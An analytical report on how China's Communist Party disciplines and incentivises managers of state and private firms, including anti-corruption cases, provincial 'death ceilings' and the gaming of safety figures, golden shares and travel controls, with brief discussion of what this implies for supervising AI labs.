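- At Sinopec, they investigated at least 25 middle and senior managers in two years, according to Caixin's *中石化集团至少25名中高层两年内被查 销售与工程领域是重灾区* (2026).
- At National Energy Group, which mines coal and generates power, they investigated more than 17 in a year and a half, according to Caixin's *国家能源集团一年半逾17名中高管被查 涉煤炭化工电力港口等领域* (2026).
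- On a single day in July 2026, the authorities announced investigations of a former chairman of State Grid and a former general manager of the mining company Minmetals, as Caixin's *反腐记｜7月末一日 双“虎”频入网* (2026) reports.

When the authorities first announce a case, they usually don't specify the offence, and they release details later, if at all. In August 2026, for example, they announced an investigation of a former director of Dongfang Electric for "suspected severe violations of Party discipline and the law", according to Xinhua's *Former Dongfang Electric board member under probe* (2026).

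Where details are available, most of the offences involve money. Sinopec's former chief accountant, Liu Yun, embezzled public property, helped others win project work and took large bribes. Fifteen of the 25 Sinopec managers worked in sales or engineering, where managers have many contracts to hand out. At National Energy Group, central inspectors had already complained of managers "living off the firm". Political conduct also comes up. Wang Yilin, who took over CNOOC in the 2011 exchange of oil executives and later chaired CNPC, confessed on television after entertaining what Caixin called a "political swindler".

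None of the offences described in these cases concerned safety. A bribe for an engineering contract may lead to a badly built refinery, but investigators charge the manager with bribery. The national figures for 2025 include 141,000 cases of "formalism and bureaucratism", a label that might cover a manager who ignored safety warnings, but they don't show how many of the cases involved this.

The regulations have the same emphasis. They require the Party committee to discuss production safety matters in advance, but don't list safety among the priorities for discipline work in state firms. Those priorities include bidding, restructuring, asset sales and the embezzlement of state property.

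### Information, a prior voice and punishment

An outside supervisor might want three things from this system: information about what a firm is doing, a say before its managers make decisions, and the power to punish them afterwards. The Party has all three in state firms, but some depend on state ownership more than others.

Of the Party's means of supervision, access to information depends least on state ownership. At State Grid, the inspection group built a search platform that connects to 17 of the company's internal systems and covers contracts, accounts and official documents. Inspectors use it about 26,000 times a year, according to 中国新闻周刊. At China Unicom, a telecommunications company, a monitoring system flagged 59 suspicious matters in a year, such as improper banquets and dealings with blacklisted suppliers. A law could give a regulator similar access to a private company's records.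 Finding a safety problem in those records would take different expertise, though, because an inspector who can spot a rigged tender may not be able to judge a reactor design or an AI model's test results.

A say before decisions are made is much closer to an owner's power, because the Party used shareholders' votes to write it into company charters. It also comes less from outside the firm than it seems, since the committee consists largely of the firm's own leaders, and it can represent the Party's view only because their careers depend on the Party. An outside body without that power over their careers would have to send its own people to the meetings. Those people would share responsibility for what they approved, so it would be awkward to punish the managers if the project went wrong.

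The authorities don't need voting shares to punish managers, and they can do so long after the managers have left the company. Liu Yun had been retired for nine years when the authorities announced his case. Fu Chengyu, the former Sinopec chairman, had been retired for eleven when they announced an investigation of him in October 2026. But investigators have authority over both men because of the men's Party membership and positions in state firms, and an executive of a private company may have neither.

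Such long delays also limit how much punishment can improve safety. The prospect of an investigation may make a manager more careful, but an investigation eleven years later can't stop a dangerous decision. Fear can also do harm. Leutert warns that anti-corruption campaigns can paralyse companies, because managers avoid anything that might later count as a mistake. Frightened managers may put off expensive repairs as well as risky projects.

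## Whether power over managers changes what firms do

Premise 2 is that power over managers changes how companies act, including on safety. The cleanest test would be to let the Organization Department choose the managers of only one of two groups of similar companies, then compare the groups' accident records ten years later. Researchers have mostly studied how a company's results affect its managers' careers instead. Their findings are still relevant, because managers have little reason to work differently if their results don't affect their careers, but the Party could consistently reward good managers without making any of them better.

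### What keeps an executive in his job

Leutert and Vortherms followed the leaders of core firms from 2003 to 2017 and found that these leaders faced modest consequences for their companies' results. They estimated how much each factor changed a leader's yearly chance of keeping a senior state post, either his own or another, holding constant things like age, experience and industry.

| Leader's situation | Change in yearly chance of keeping a senior state post | Statistical significance |
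|---|---|---|
| Return on assets fell from the year before | −3.6 points | 10% level |
| Tie to the head of the Organization Department | +5.0 points | 5% level |
| Tie to the national leadership | +3.1 points | Not significant |
| Tie to the head of SASAC | +2.7 points | Not significant |
| Each additional tie | +2.1 points | 5% level |

Overall, leaders with a tie had about a 92% chance of staying in a given year and leaders without one about 88%, so unconnected leaders left about 50% more often. If those rates stayed constant for five years, 66% of the connected leaders would remain and 53% of the others.

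Having a patron didn't seem to excuse a leader's bad results. Leutert and Vortherms found no significant difference in how much performance counted for leaders with and without a patron. Age mattered more than either performance or patronage.

The measure of ties partly reflects how recently a leader was appointed. Every new leader starts out connected, because the superior who oversaw his appointment is still in office, and new leaders seldom leave at once. The study controls for age and years in post, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

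Zhang, Liu and Yuan, in *Career Mobility and Performance Evaluation of China’s SOE Managerial Elites*, studied 1,250 chairmen, chief executives and Party secretaries of listed state companies between 2003 and 2012. They sorted job changes into promotions, sideways moves and demotions. In companies belonging to the central government, a higher return on assets made promotion more likely, while holding a political position, such as a seat in the national legislature, had no detectable effect. In companies belonging to provinces and cities, a political position made promotion more likely, while return on assets had no detectable effect. Political position mattered most in companies belonging to cities and counties.

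The two studies measure different things, so their findings on whether connections help in central firms may not conflict. A patron in the Organization Department may help a chairman keep his job even if a seat in the legislature doesn't help a subsidiary's chief executive get a better one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that local governments care more about connections because they rely on their companies for jobs and other political goals. Central and local governments therefore seem to reward different conduct, even though they hold the same kind of power over managers.

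Poor results alone rarely led to demotion. According to Zhang and colleagues, more than 85% of demotions followed a crime, a regulator's penalty or a scandal. Only 55 of the 1,250 leaders left because of crimes, compared with 276 demotions, so most of that 85% must have followed penalties or scandals. The study doesn't break down the penalties by cause, but if many were for accidents, that would be direct evidence that poor safety damages a manager's career.

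Neither study shows that managers behaved differently because of these consequences. The statistics would look the same if the Organization Department kept the heads of profitable companies and retired the others, but executives never considered this when making decisions. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future research to find out how evaluation affects managers' decisions and attitude to risk.

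### Targets and "independent kingdoms"

The executives at least know what their owner wants. SASAC has them sign contracts with annual and full-term targets for measures such as total profit, return on net assets and revenue growth. Under its scoring handbook, financial performance counts for 70% of the score and management for 30%, according to Zhang and colleagues.

SASAC judges the heads of state-owned firms on many targets, and the list has grown. China Daily's *China renews evaluation methods for SOE leaders* reports that the appraisal methods introduced in 2019 cover efficiency, innovation, international presence, risk control, energy conservation and environmental protection. *China to Start Rating Chiefs of Central SOEs Based on Stock Performance* (Dou, 2024) reports that SASAC said in January 2024 it would also judge company heads on the stock-market performance of their listed businesses.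 An executive with this many goals has some freedom to choose among them, because he can excuse missing the energy target by saying he was working to meet the innovation target.

Brødsgaard describes the large central firms as "independent kingdoms", which suggests that executives use this freedom. He believes appointments are the Party's main means of control, and he could still be right if the Party sets a company's general direction by choosing its leaders and leaves most other decisions to the managers.

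The 2011 exchange of oil executives also suggests that the power to appoint chairmen was not enough to control them, if the Party partly meant the exchange to curb over-powerful chairmen, as Downs and Meidan think. The exchange did not solve the problem either, since both of the men it put in charge of oil companies later got into trouble with the Party.

This matters for safety, which depends heavily on routine decisions that nobody in Beijing sees. A refinery manager decides how often to replace a valve, how many hours a crew can work and whether to stop production over a strange noise. The Party can easily tell whether a company has built the pipeline it asked for, but it can't easily tell whether the company maintains it properly. Similarly, outsiders can see when an AI lab releases a model, but not how hard its staff looked for problems beforehand.

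### How accidents count against executives

State-firm executives can be penalized when people die at their companies. In November 2013 SASAC said it would revise its safety evaluation rules to increase the punishment for companies involved in major accidents. China Daily (2013) reported that SASAC's vice-chairman, Huang Shuhe, called safety law a "red line" but didn't elaborate. The announcement suggests SASAC thought its existing penalties were too weak.

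The rules of Yunnan province's state-assets commission (2023), based on SASAC's interim safety measures for central firms, show more clearly how such a system works. The commission must ensure that the head of each company takes chief responsibility for safety, and must assess how well company leaders carry out their safety duties. It can also organise inspections. It joins investigations of major accidents and ensures that the rules on punishing those responsible are applied to its companies.

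The Yunnan commission does all this as the companies' investor. If SASAC also acts as an investor when it takes its measures, the most direct link between accidents and executives' careers comes from the state's ownership, and the Organization Department's separate power may add little. A safety penalty that lowered a chairman's annual SASAC grade would cost him money, but outsiders can't tell whether it would also hurt his next appointment.

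Companies pass the pressure down to their own managers. CNPC's *安全生产考核评比办法* (2005), the oil company's safety assessment rules, had each subsidiary score itself out of 1,000, and head office made spot checks. A subsidiary could apply for recognition as a safe company if it scored above 900, met its accident targets and satisfied the safety requirements in its leaders' performance assessment.

The rules for coal mining were closer to supervisory leverage, because the bodies that issued them did not own the mines. The national safety regulator and the Ministry of Supervision jointly set penalties for government officials and state-firm staff, ranging from warnings to demotion and dismissal. CECC's *Government Issues New Coal Mine Provisions as Mining Fatalities Increase*, from a US government commission that monitors China, lists offences that include leaving a known danger uncorrected until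 it causes an accident, letting a mine operate after it has lost its licence, and concealing or misreporting an accident. The penalties for concealment suggest that the regulators expected people to hide accidents.

These rules show that an accident can end a manager's career, but not whether they made mines and refineries safer. The best evidence on that comes from a scheme for government officials.

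### The death ceilings

In January 2004 China's State Council ordered the government to set safety targets for the whole country and for each region. The national safety regulator then gave every province annual "death ceilings", one for all accidental deaths and others for particular industries and causes, including coal mining, railways, fires and road accidents. The target for the first year was a national reduction of 2.5%. Provinces reported their deaths every quarter, and the *People's Daily* published the figures beside the ceilings. Officials' chances of promotion suffered if their province exceeded its ceiling.

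According to figures collected in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017), reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012. Taken at face value, the drop is very strong evidence that career incentives can save lives.

But the figures were hard to believe from the start. In 2005, China reported 7.6 road deaths per 100,000 people, about half the American rate, and a workplace death rate almost the same as in the United States, a far richer country.

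Fisman and Wang looked for manipulation by dividing each province's deaths by its ceiling. Because deaths depend partly on luck, about as many provinces should have finished slightly above their ceilings as slightly below them if officials reported honestly. But in every category, the number of provinces dropped sharply just above the ceiling.

The timing was also suspicious. Except in coal mining, the break appeared only in the final quarter, when officials could see how close they were to the limit. Figures for the first three quarters showed no similar break at three-quarters of the annual ceiling.

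Real safety work could explain some of this. An official whose province was near its ceiling in October might have closed dangerous mines until January. But he could hardly have controlled whether the year ended with 99 deaths or 101, whereas someone editing the records could. The break was also smallest for fires and for accidents that killed three or more people, which are harder to hide or reclassify.

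Officials had several ways to improve the figures. A road death counted towards the ceiling only if the victim died within seven days, which gave officials a reason to keep badly injured people alive for at least a week. It was also unclear whether deaths at unlicensed companies counted as workplace deaths. The regulator said in a 2007 note that they did, but the note had no legal force.

Officials could presumably have reported far fewer deaths than they did, but a suspiciously low figure might have attracted attention. It would also have made the next year's ceiling harder to meet, because each ceiling depended heavily on the previous year's deaths. Fisman and Wang found no sign that officials exaggerated deaths to get a higher ceiling.

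By June 2015, 20 of China's 31 provinces, starting with Guangdong in 2005, had also adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which blocked the promotion of local officials who missed their safety targets. Provinces introduced the rules at different times, which allows a before-and-after comparison. Provinces without the rules exceeded about 19% of their ceilings on deaths. The chance of exceeding a ceiling was about 10 percentage points lower under the rules, so they may have halved the failures. But this result is significant only at the 10% level, and Fisman and Wang found no significant effect on the ratio of deaths to the ceiling.

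Fisman and Wang caution that they can't rule out real improvements in safety. Provinces may have prevented many deaths and also hidden some. Without reliable figures for actual deaths or for spending on safety, nobody can tell how much of the 45% came from prevention and how much from hiding deaths. They add that the central government may not have minded the hiding, if its main aim was to reduce public anger by publishing better numbers every year.

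The ceilings and promotion rules applied to government officials, not company managers. A vice-mayor could inspect or close a mine, but he didn't run it. The scheme therefore shows how officials respond when their careers depend on a safety figure, but it is little direct evidence of how the head of an oil company would respond. Officials and state-firm executives share a career system, and both know more about local accidents than their superiors do, so executives probably react the same way at least sometimes.

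### Connected companies and their regulators

The Party's personnel system relies on people moving between government and business, and this movement may itself make workplaces more dangerous. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, examined listed companies in mining, chemicals, metals, oil and construction from 2008 to 2013, using data that cover 1,332 deaths. They called a company "connected" if a top executive had been a mayor or vice-mayor in its home city, or had held a provincial or national post of at least that rank.

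The average death rate was 0.084 per 1,000 workers a year at connected companies and 0.024 at the others. After adjusting for other differences, Fisman and Wang estimated that the rate was two to three times as high at connected companies. The pattern also appeared within individual companies as connected executives arrived and left, so differences between companies, such as dangerous ones hiring more former officials, can't explain all of it.

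The likely reason is that inspectors left connected companies alone. These companies had fewer reports of major safety violations than others in years without a death, but the same rate in years with one. A former vice-mayor could apparently discourage an inspection but couldn't cover up a fatal accident. Investors seem to have understood this, since connected companies' shares fell by as much as 9% relative to others in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident. The companies were also less likely to employ connected executives the following year.

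After provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, death rates fell, mainly at connected companies, so the link between connections and deaths weakened. Fisman and Wang explain this with a model in which an inspector weighs the trouble of confronting a powerful company against the damage to his own career if its workers die. The rules increase that damage, which gives him more reason to inspect the companies he used to avoid.

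This is the best evidence here that power over careers can improve safety, though Fisman and Wang call these results suggestive. The death counts come largely from company disclosures and accident records, so the result doesn't depend on provincial totals alone. But provinces chose when to adopt the rules, and the rules gave local officials a reason to help companies hide deaths as well as prevent them.

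The study is also limited evidence about the Party's own appointees, because more than 90% of the connected executives came from city governments and the sample included private companies. A chairman chosen by the Organization Department is a different case, though he may outrank the local inspector by even more.

The findings support a narrower claim than premise 2. Career pressure seems to have worked on the inspectors, who supervised companies, and it may have saved lives that way. There is much less evidence that pressure on the companies' own heads saved lives.

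After provinces adopted the promotion rules, they also fined connected companies less often for pollution, which suggests that the improvement in safety had a downside. Fisman and Wang suggest that the companies, having lost some of their protection from safety rules, used their influence to get more protection from pollution rules.

### Why a safety score can make a company less safe

Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning, which Liu used to explain why the Party doesn't simply pay executives for profit, also applies when an employer can measure one kind of safety but not another. A manager has limited effort to divide between them, so a larger reward for the measurable kind draws effort away from the other.

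Suppose a refinery manager has 20 hours a week for safety. She can spend them preventing minor injuries or inspecting pressure valves. The company counts the injuries, but nobody checks whether she inspects the valves. If she did neither, the refinery would have 30 minor injuries a year and a 3% yearly chance of an explosion. Each weekly hour spent on injuries prevents one injury a year, and each weekly hour spent on valves lowers the yearly chance of an explosion by 0.1 percentage points. An injury costs 100,000 yuan and an explosion costs 1 billion.

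If she spends *a* hours on injuries and *b* hours on valves, the expected yearly cost in millions of yuan is:

0.1 × (30 − *a*) + 1,000 × (0.03 − 0.001*b*)

Without a bonus, she has no financial reason to prefer either task and splits her time equally. When the company offers her 10,000 yuan a year for each injury she prevents, she spends all her time preventing injuries.

| | Hours on injuries | Hours on valves | Injuries a year | Yearly chance of explosion | Expected yearly cost |
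|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 10 | 10 | 20 | 2% | 22 million yuan |
| Bonus, same total hours | 20 | 0 | 10 | 3% | 31 million yuan |
| Bonus, five extra hours | 15 | 10 | 15 | 2% | 21.5 million yuan |

In the second row, the company's safety record has improved by half, but the expected cost of accidents has risen by about 40%. She hasn't falsified anything, since injuries did fall.

The company probably won't notice its mistake, either. Even with a 3% yearly risk of an explosion, the chance of three years without one is 91%. The listed-company leaders in Zhang and colleagues' study stayed in their posts for just over three years on average, so most managers who neglected the valves would have moved on with an excellent record.

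In the third row, the bonus persuades her to work five more hours without cutting back on the valves, and the refinery becomes slightly safer. The bonus can do harm only when the two tasks compete for the same time, money or staff.

The company could also punish her for an explosion. Moving an hour from valves to injuries earns her 10,000 yuan and raises the risk of an explosion by 0.1 percentage points, so the penalty would have to exceed 10 million yuan to deter her, or about eleven years' pay for the chairman of State Grid. Few managers could pay such a fine, but losing a career might be almost as severe a penalty, which is an argument for using power over careers where the harm is rare and very large. The threat works only if she believes she will be punished even after she has left the job. The Party can punish its members after they leave, as its investigations of retired oil executives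 show.

Another solution is to reward the measured task less. Fisman and Wang, drawing on related work by Holmström, note that weak rewards, or none, may be best for results that are hard to observe or easy to manipulate. In the example, the refinery was safer before the manager was offered a bonus.

### Judging a lab by its incidents

Suppose an outside body could remove an AI lab's chief executive and judged him by the number of safety incidents the lab reported each year. An incident might be a model helping a user plan an attack or getting around its restrictions during a test.

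The chief executive could lower the number by making the models safer. He could also move staff from testing for rare but catastrophic abilities to blocking minor failures that users complain about. Like the refinery manager's choice, this would improve the lab's record while the worst risks grew. Or he could keep a risky model for internal use, where fewer outsiders would see it fail.

Incident counts also depend on how closely a lab monitors its models, because labs find many incidents only by looking for them. If two labs each have 40 incidents a year, but one monitors closely and finds 30 while the other finds 10, the second will appear three times as safe. The easiest way for the first lab to match the second's figure would be to monitor less.

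Chinese officials argued over the day on which a crash victim died, even though a death is about as clear an event as a regulator can count. What counts as an AI incident is much less clear. If the lab set the definition, its chief executive could improve his record by changing it.

Some of China's safety rules suggest partial remedies. The coal-mine provisions made concealing an accident a separate offence, so a manager who hid one risked a second punishment. In April 2025 the Party and the government issued measures that provide for unannounced site visits and the handling of public complaints, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out measures for work safety assessment, inspection* (2025). The visits and complaints give inspectors information that doesn't come from the people they are assessing. The equivalents at a lab would be outside testers with access to internal models and protection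 for employees who report problems.

The outside body could also judge the chief executive's whole record instead of a single number, as the Organization Department does with its executives. That would make it harder for him to improve one figure at the expense of everything else. But a broad judgement leaves more room for favouritism. In Leutert and Vortherms's data, a tie to the head of the department that judged him helped a leader stay in office more than any other tie did.

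## What the Party can do in firms the state does not own

Private investors own the frontier labs, so their closest Chinese counterparts are private technology companies. Premise 3 is that someone could hold power over a company's managers without owning it. Such power should be easy to find in China, because the Party has no political rivals and faces few legal checks.

### Shareholdings as a poor guide to control

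*Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2015) argues that the Chinese state has less control over state firms, and more over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest.

State firms could ignore their owner for years. In March 2010 SASAC ordered 78 central firms whose main business wasn't property to leave the property market, because the government wanted to slow the rise in house prices. By December 2012 fewer than a quarter had obeyed, and many of the others had expanded their property business. SASAC also set up a holding company to absorb about two dozen smaller central firms, but a year later only one had joined.

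State bodies held 51% of the company that was the largest shareholder in ZTE, a telecommunications equipment maker. They gave up control by contract, leaving management to the private minority shareholders in exchange for a guaranteed minimum return.

Private firms obeyed officials who held no shares in them. In 2010 China's main cooking oil producers were raising prices or planning to. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, called their executives in for "interviews" three times. It had formal authority over the prices of only a few products, not including cooking oil, but it told the producers to freeze prices for four months, and they did.

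The NDRC used the same method on two state-owned liquor companies, Maotai and Wuliangye, which had set minimum resale prices. After interviews and a warning about competition law, both dropped the policy. Milhaupt and Zheng point out that the state, as controlling shareholder, could have acted through the companies' boards but chose to act as a regulator.

The paper's evidence on state firms is weaker than it looks, and the paper itself calls it circumstantial. SASAC issued the property order but doesn't choose the heads of the core firms, so a chairman who ignored SASAC might still have obeyed the Party's Organization Department. The paper was also written before the Party had inspected most of the core firms and written itself into company charters, so the Party's control may be tighter now.

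The evidence on private firms bears more directly on premise 3, but it concerns prices and mergers. Officials did not choose who ran a private company in any of these cases. In the hardest case, the state prevailed by becoming an owner. Shandong province wanted the private Rizhao Steel to merge with the state-owned Shandong Steel. Rizhao's owner objected repeatedly and moved 30% of its assets into a company listed in Hong Kong, but Shandong Steel still acquired 67% of Rizhao in 2009.

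### Capture and dependence

Milhaupt and Zheng attribute the pattern to "capture", by which they mean that companies win special advantages from the government by serving the leadership's goals. This is broader than the word's usual meaning, that an industry has gained control of its regulator.

The process starts with the state handing out cheap credit, subsidies, permits and protected markets. Few procedural rules limit who gets them, so a company that wants to grow needs allies in government. Some companies find them through bribes or family ties, but a promising company can also offer growth, which local officials need to get promoted. Once a company has the state's support, it can't easily do without it. The private carmaker Geely received $141 million in subsidies in 2011, equal to more than half its net profit that year.

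Large private companies also have close personal ties to the state. Milhaupt and Zheng found that the founder or controlling owner of 95 of China's 100 largest private companies was or had been a member of a political body such as a people's congress. The Party may invite anyone who has built a large company to join these bodies, so this doesn't show that the ties made the companies successful.

A firm can depend on the state so heavily that the state can force out its chief executive. In the clearest example in Milhaupt and Zheng, the Obama administration forced out Rick Wagoner, the head of General Motors, in March 2009 by threatening to withhold further bailout money. The government didn't acquire its 60% stake until June. It had power over the company's top post before it became the main owner, but only because General Motors couldn't survive without its money.

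A government can also depend on a firm. Huawei received government support after it developed a telephone switch with more capacity than any other on the Chinese market. A government that relies on one company to catch up with foreign rivals has a reason to overlook its faults. AI labs could benefit from this as much as makers of telephone switches.

### Posts, people and decisions

The Party and the state can influence a private company in several ways, not all of which give them power over its managers. Personnel power is power over a post, while supervisory leverage comes from power over a person, whatever job that person holds. Power over a decision is the ability to order or block a particular choice, whoever makes it.

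| Means of influence | Post | Person | Decision | Needs shares? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party organisation in the company | Rarely | Party members | Rarely | No |
| Golden share | One board seat | No | Veto on some matters | Yes, about 1% |
| Licences, fines, computing and subsidies | No | Indirectly | Yes | No |
| Travel approval | No | Yes | No | No |
| Detention | Can empty it | Yes | Indirectly | No |

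Party organisations are common in private companies but have far weaker rights there than in state firms. The 2019 regulations on Party committees cover only companies that the state controls. A private company can grant similar rights in its charter, but Lin and Milhaupt's figures imply that only about 33 listed private firms let the Party nominate directors and managers. These firms come closest to giving the Party power over personnel without ownership, but their shareholders had to approve it.

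CSIS found that some of Tencent's senior managers also help lead its Party organisation. This gives the Party direct access to managers whom it can discipline as members. But they may have joined the Party organisation's leadership because they already ran important parts of Tencent, so the overlap doesn't show that the Party gave any of them their jobs.

### A golden share at Weibo

A golden share is a small shareholding that carries special rights. Governments outside China also use them, including the United States at U.S. Steel. Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the rights that came with one such stake in China.

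Weibo, which runs a social media platform, is a listed Cayman Islands company. Because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, it operates largely through a Chinese company called Weimeng, in which it owns no shares. Four employees of Weibo or its parent company hold 99% of Weimeng. They have signed contracts that give Weibo almost all the economic benefits and their votes, including their votes on directors, so Weibo has personnel power over Weimeng without ownership.

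A company called WangTouTongDa (Beijing) Technology bought the other 1% in April 2020, for 10.7 million yuan (about $1.5 million). It isn't party to the contracts, so Weibo can't vote its shares or force it to sell them. According to the annual report, its rights include:

- appointing one of Weimeng's three directors
- vetoing certain matters related to decisions about content
- vetoing certain future financings
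- the usual economic rights of a 1% shareholder

The annual report describes the buyer only as a third party. *China's crackdown on Big Tech*, by Datenna, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, treats the stake as a state golden share but names a different Weibo unit.

The director can hear the board's discussions but can be outvoted two to one, and the listed rights don't include choosing or dismissing Weimeng's managers. The vetoes are stronger, because the other directors can't override them. This golden share therefore gives its holder more power over the company's decisions than over who manages it.

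Other golden shares may go further and carry real power over personnel. Sayari (2026), another data company, examined arrangements at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and lists approval of senior personnel among the rights attached to them. The Weibo report doesn't mention such a right, but it introduces some of the rights with "such as", so it may omit others. As a company's own securities filing, the Weibo report is better evidence than a vendor's summary, but it covers only one company.

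The known stakes are also poorly placed to affect AI safety. In January 2023 a fund belonging to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary, which Wei (2023), in *China's New Way to Control Its Biggest Companies*, identifies as the company's digital-media unit. Sayari finds that the government has concentrated on media and content companies so far. A board seat at a video business probably gives the CAC no say over how Alibaba tests its AI models.

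### Fines, computing and "proactive alignment"

Regulators can punish a private company severely for a decision they dislike. *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* (Nye and Sun, 2026) describes two cases from the technology crackdown that began in late 2020. The ride-hailing company Didi went ahead with a New York listing in June 2021, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) later fined it 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). The authorities also suspended the listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan.

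Nye and Sun argue that such punishments have since become less necessary, because companies now work out what the state wants and do it before they are told, which they call "proactive alignment". In February 2025 Xi Jinping told private businesses that they "must unify thinking and action" with the Party. A week later Alibaba announced it would spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years.

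They think newer AI companies have fitted themselves to state priorities from the start:

- DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and used its trading revenue instead of foreign venture capital. It released its models under a very permissive open-source licence before the government announced support for open-source AI. It also gave the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon early access to its V4 model.
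- Zhipu, a start-up that came out of Tsinghua University, trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips, in line with Beijing's wish to stop relying on American ones.

The state rewards such choices with computing power, which American export controls have made scarce. In March 2025 Shenzhen gave more than 40 AI and robotics companies computing vouchers worth nearly 200 million yuan in total. Shanghai followed with 6 billion yuan of vouchers, which can cover the whole cost of renting computing power for some companies.

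Nye and Sun show that the companies' choices match state policy, but most of those choices have commercial explanations. Alibaba had probably started preparing such a large plan before Xi spoke, and customers were ordering AI computing faster than the company could install it. Zhipu turned to Huawei after the United States put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025. High-Flyer spent 1.2 billion yuan in 2019 and 2021, partly to stockpile about 10,000 advanced chips, which any company planning to train large models would have wanted.

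The vouchers also seem too small to control the largest companies. The biggest single grant in Shenzhen was 10 million yuan, and Shanghai's computing vouchers together are worth less than 2% of Alibaba's three-year plan. DeepSeek doesn't depend on outside money, which should make it harder to influence through funding. Subsidies probably matter most to start-ups that can't pay for their own computing.

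The government has more influence over who may own a lab. In late April 2026 the NDRC and other agencies told AI companies including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American capital unless they had clearance, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Beijing also blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up. A state that can veto a company's investors has some indirect influence over its future managers, since investors often ask for board seats, but the veto doesn't let it choose the chief executive.

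### Passports and detention

The travel restrictions apply to individuals, so they look most like the Party's treatment of its own cadres. The Next Web relays a Bloomberg report that private AI companies were asking leading researchers to hand over their passports because their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. The employers keep the passports. The rule sometimes appears as company policy and sometimes as government guidance, and no court reviews it. The practice started at DeepSeek in March, but The Next Web's dates conflict on whether the year was 2025 or 2026.

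The government then gave part of this power a legal basis. Rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 allow exit bans on people who endanger the country's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Citizens who break the rules on importing and exporting technology can also be barred from leaving. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said outsiders would learn only from actual cases how China uses these broad powers.

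Later that month Bloomberg reported, from unnamed sources, that the restrictions had spread to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who now need approval even for a short holiday abroad (summarised in 吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*). The wider restrictions cover well-known start-up founders and the heads of companies that the government considers strategic. Bloomberg had reported in May that leading AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel.

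Executives of state firms, nuclear scientists and some university researchers already faced exit controls, which sometimes extended to their families. In this one respect, the government has begun to treat the founder of a private AI company like the chairman of a state oil company, and it didn't need shares or a board seat to do so.

But the power to approve travel is narrow, because a founder who is refused a trip to California still runs his company. It would give officials leverage over his business decisions only if they granted or refused trips according to how he ran the company. The reports describe a screening system meant to stop secrets from leaving the country and give no example of officials using it this way.

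Exit controls make other threats more credible. A founder who can move abroad with his family can escape most penalties, whereas one who needs permission to leave must consider what officials might do to him later. The most serious threat is detention. The investment banker Bao Fan disappeared from public view in February 2023. His company, China Renaissance, then announced that he was cooperating with an investigation by the Chinese authorities, and he resigned as chairman and chief executive a year later. Detention can therefore remove the head of a private company, but it doesn't give the authorities a right to appoint a successor.

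### Who appoints the leaders of Zhipu

Zhipu is a useful test because it has state investors and, unlike DeepSeek, has published documents for a stock-market listing. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026 under the name Knowledge Atlas.

No single shareholder controls Zhipu, according to the pre-listing documents described in Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Takes First Step Toward IPO With Pre-Listing Tutoring*. But its founders acted together. Co-founder Tang Jie, chairman Liu Debing and their allies controlled 36.96% of the votes, according to Digitimes' report on the same pre-listing process.

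The listing diluted that share but left the group well ahead of other investors. The market-data service etnet lists a 20.82% interest for Liu at the time of the listing. Knowledge Atlas' *于2026年6月22日举行之年度股东会投票表决结果* (2026), which reports the votes at the company's annual meeting, shows that Liu personally owned only 0.2% of the company. His shares and the unlisted shares of three partnerships add up exactly to etnet's figure.

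Adding Tang, two other senior figures and the partnerships' listed shares brings the total to about 30% of the company, or 38% of the shares represented at the meeting. The founders' group could lose a vote on a director if nearly everyone else opposed it, but the first resolutions listed in the company's results, such as approval of the board's annual report, passed with at least 98.8% support.

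The state is also an investor in Zhipu. Shanghai's state-backed funds put 1 billion yuan into the company in 2025, according to Caixin Global (2025). In June 2026 a fund named after the national social security fund held 1.5% of Zhipu's shares. Zhipu is therefore a private company with some state ownership, and any influence the state has over it may come partly from those shares.

In December 2025 Knowledge Atlas named its nine directors and proposed directors: three executives, three non-executives and three independents. In the announcement, the company didn't say who nominated them or identify any as a state representative. On paper, the founders' group has the largest say over the board, and through the board over the chief executive.

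State bodies have a clearer say over Zhipu's fundraising. According to Knowledge Atlas, the company plans to sell new shares in Shanghai, which requires approval from the securities regulator and the stock exchange. A regulator could delay approval until Zhipu met some other demand, though nothing suggests that any regulator has done so.

Stock-exchange filings record formal rights, so a private conversation would not appear in them. If Zhipu needed a new chief executive, the founders would be unwise to choose someone Beijing distrusted, and officials might not need to tell them so. The Party would then have some influence over the appointment without any right to make it. But the reporting described here on Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba includes no case of officials choosing or dismissing the head of an AI business.

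### What officials have used these powers for

Officials have used their powers over private technology companies mainly for secrecy, content control and industrial policy. The travel rules protect technical secrets. Weibo's minority shareholder can veto decisions about content. The vouchers steer computing power towards fields such as chips and robotics, and the limits on American investment keep Chinese AI companies in Chinese hands.

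The case closest to a safety decision concerns model releases. In October 2026, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another AI company, had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Days earlier, Beijing had proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and AI agents. If officials can refuse or delay registration, they can affect whether and how a lab releases a model.

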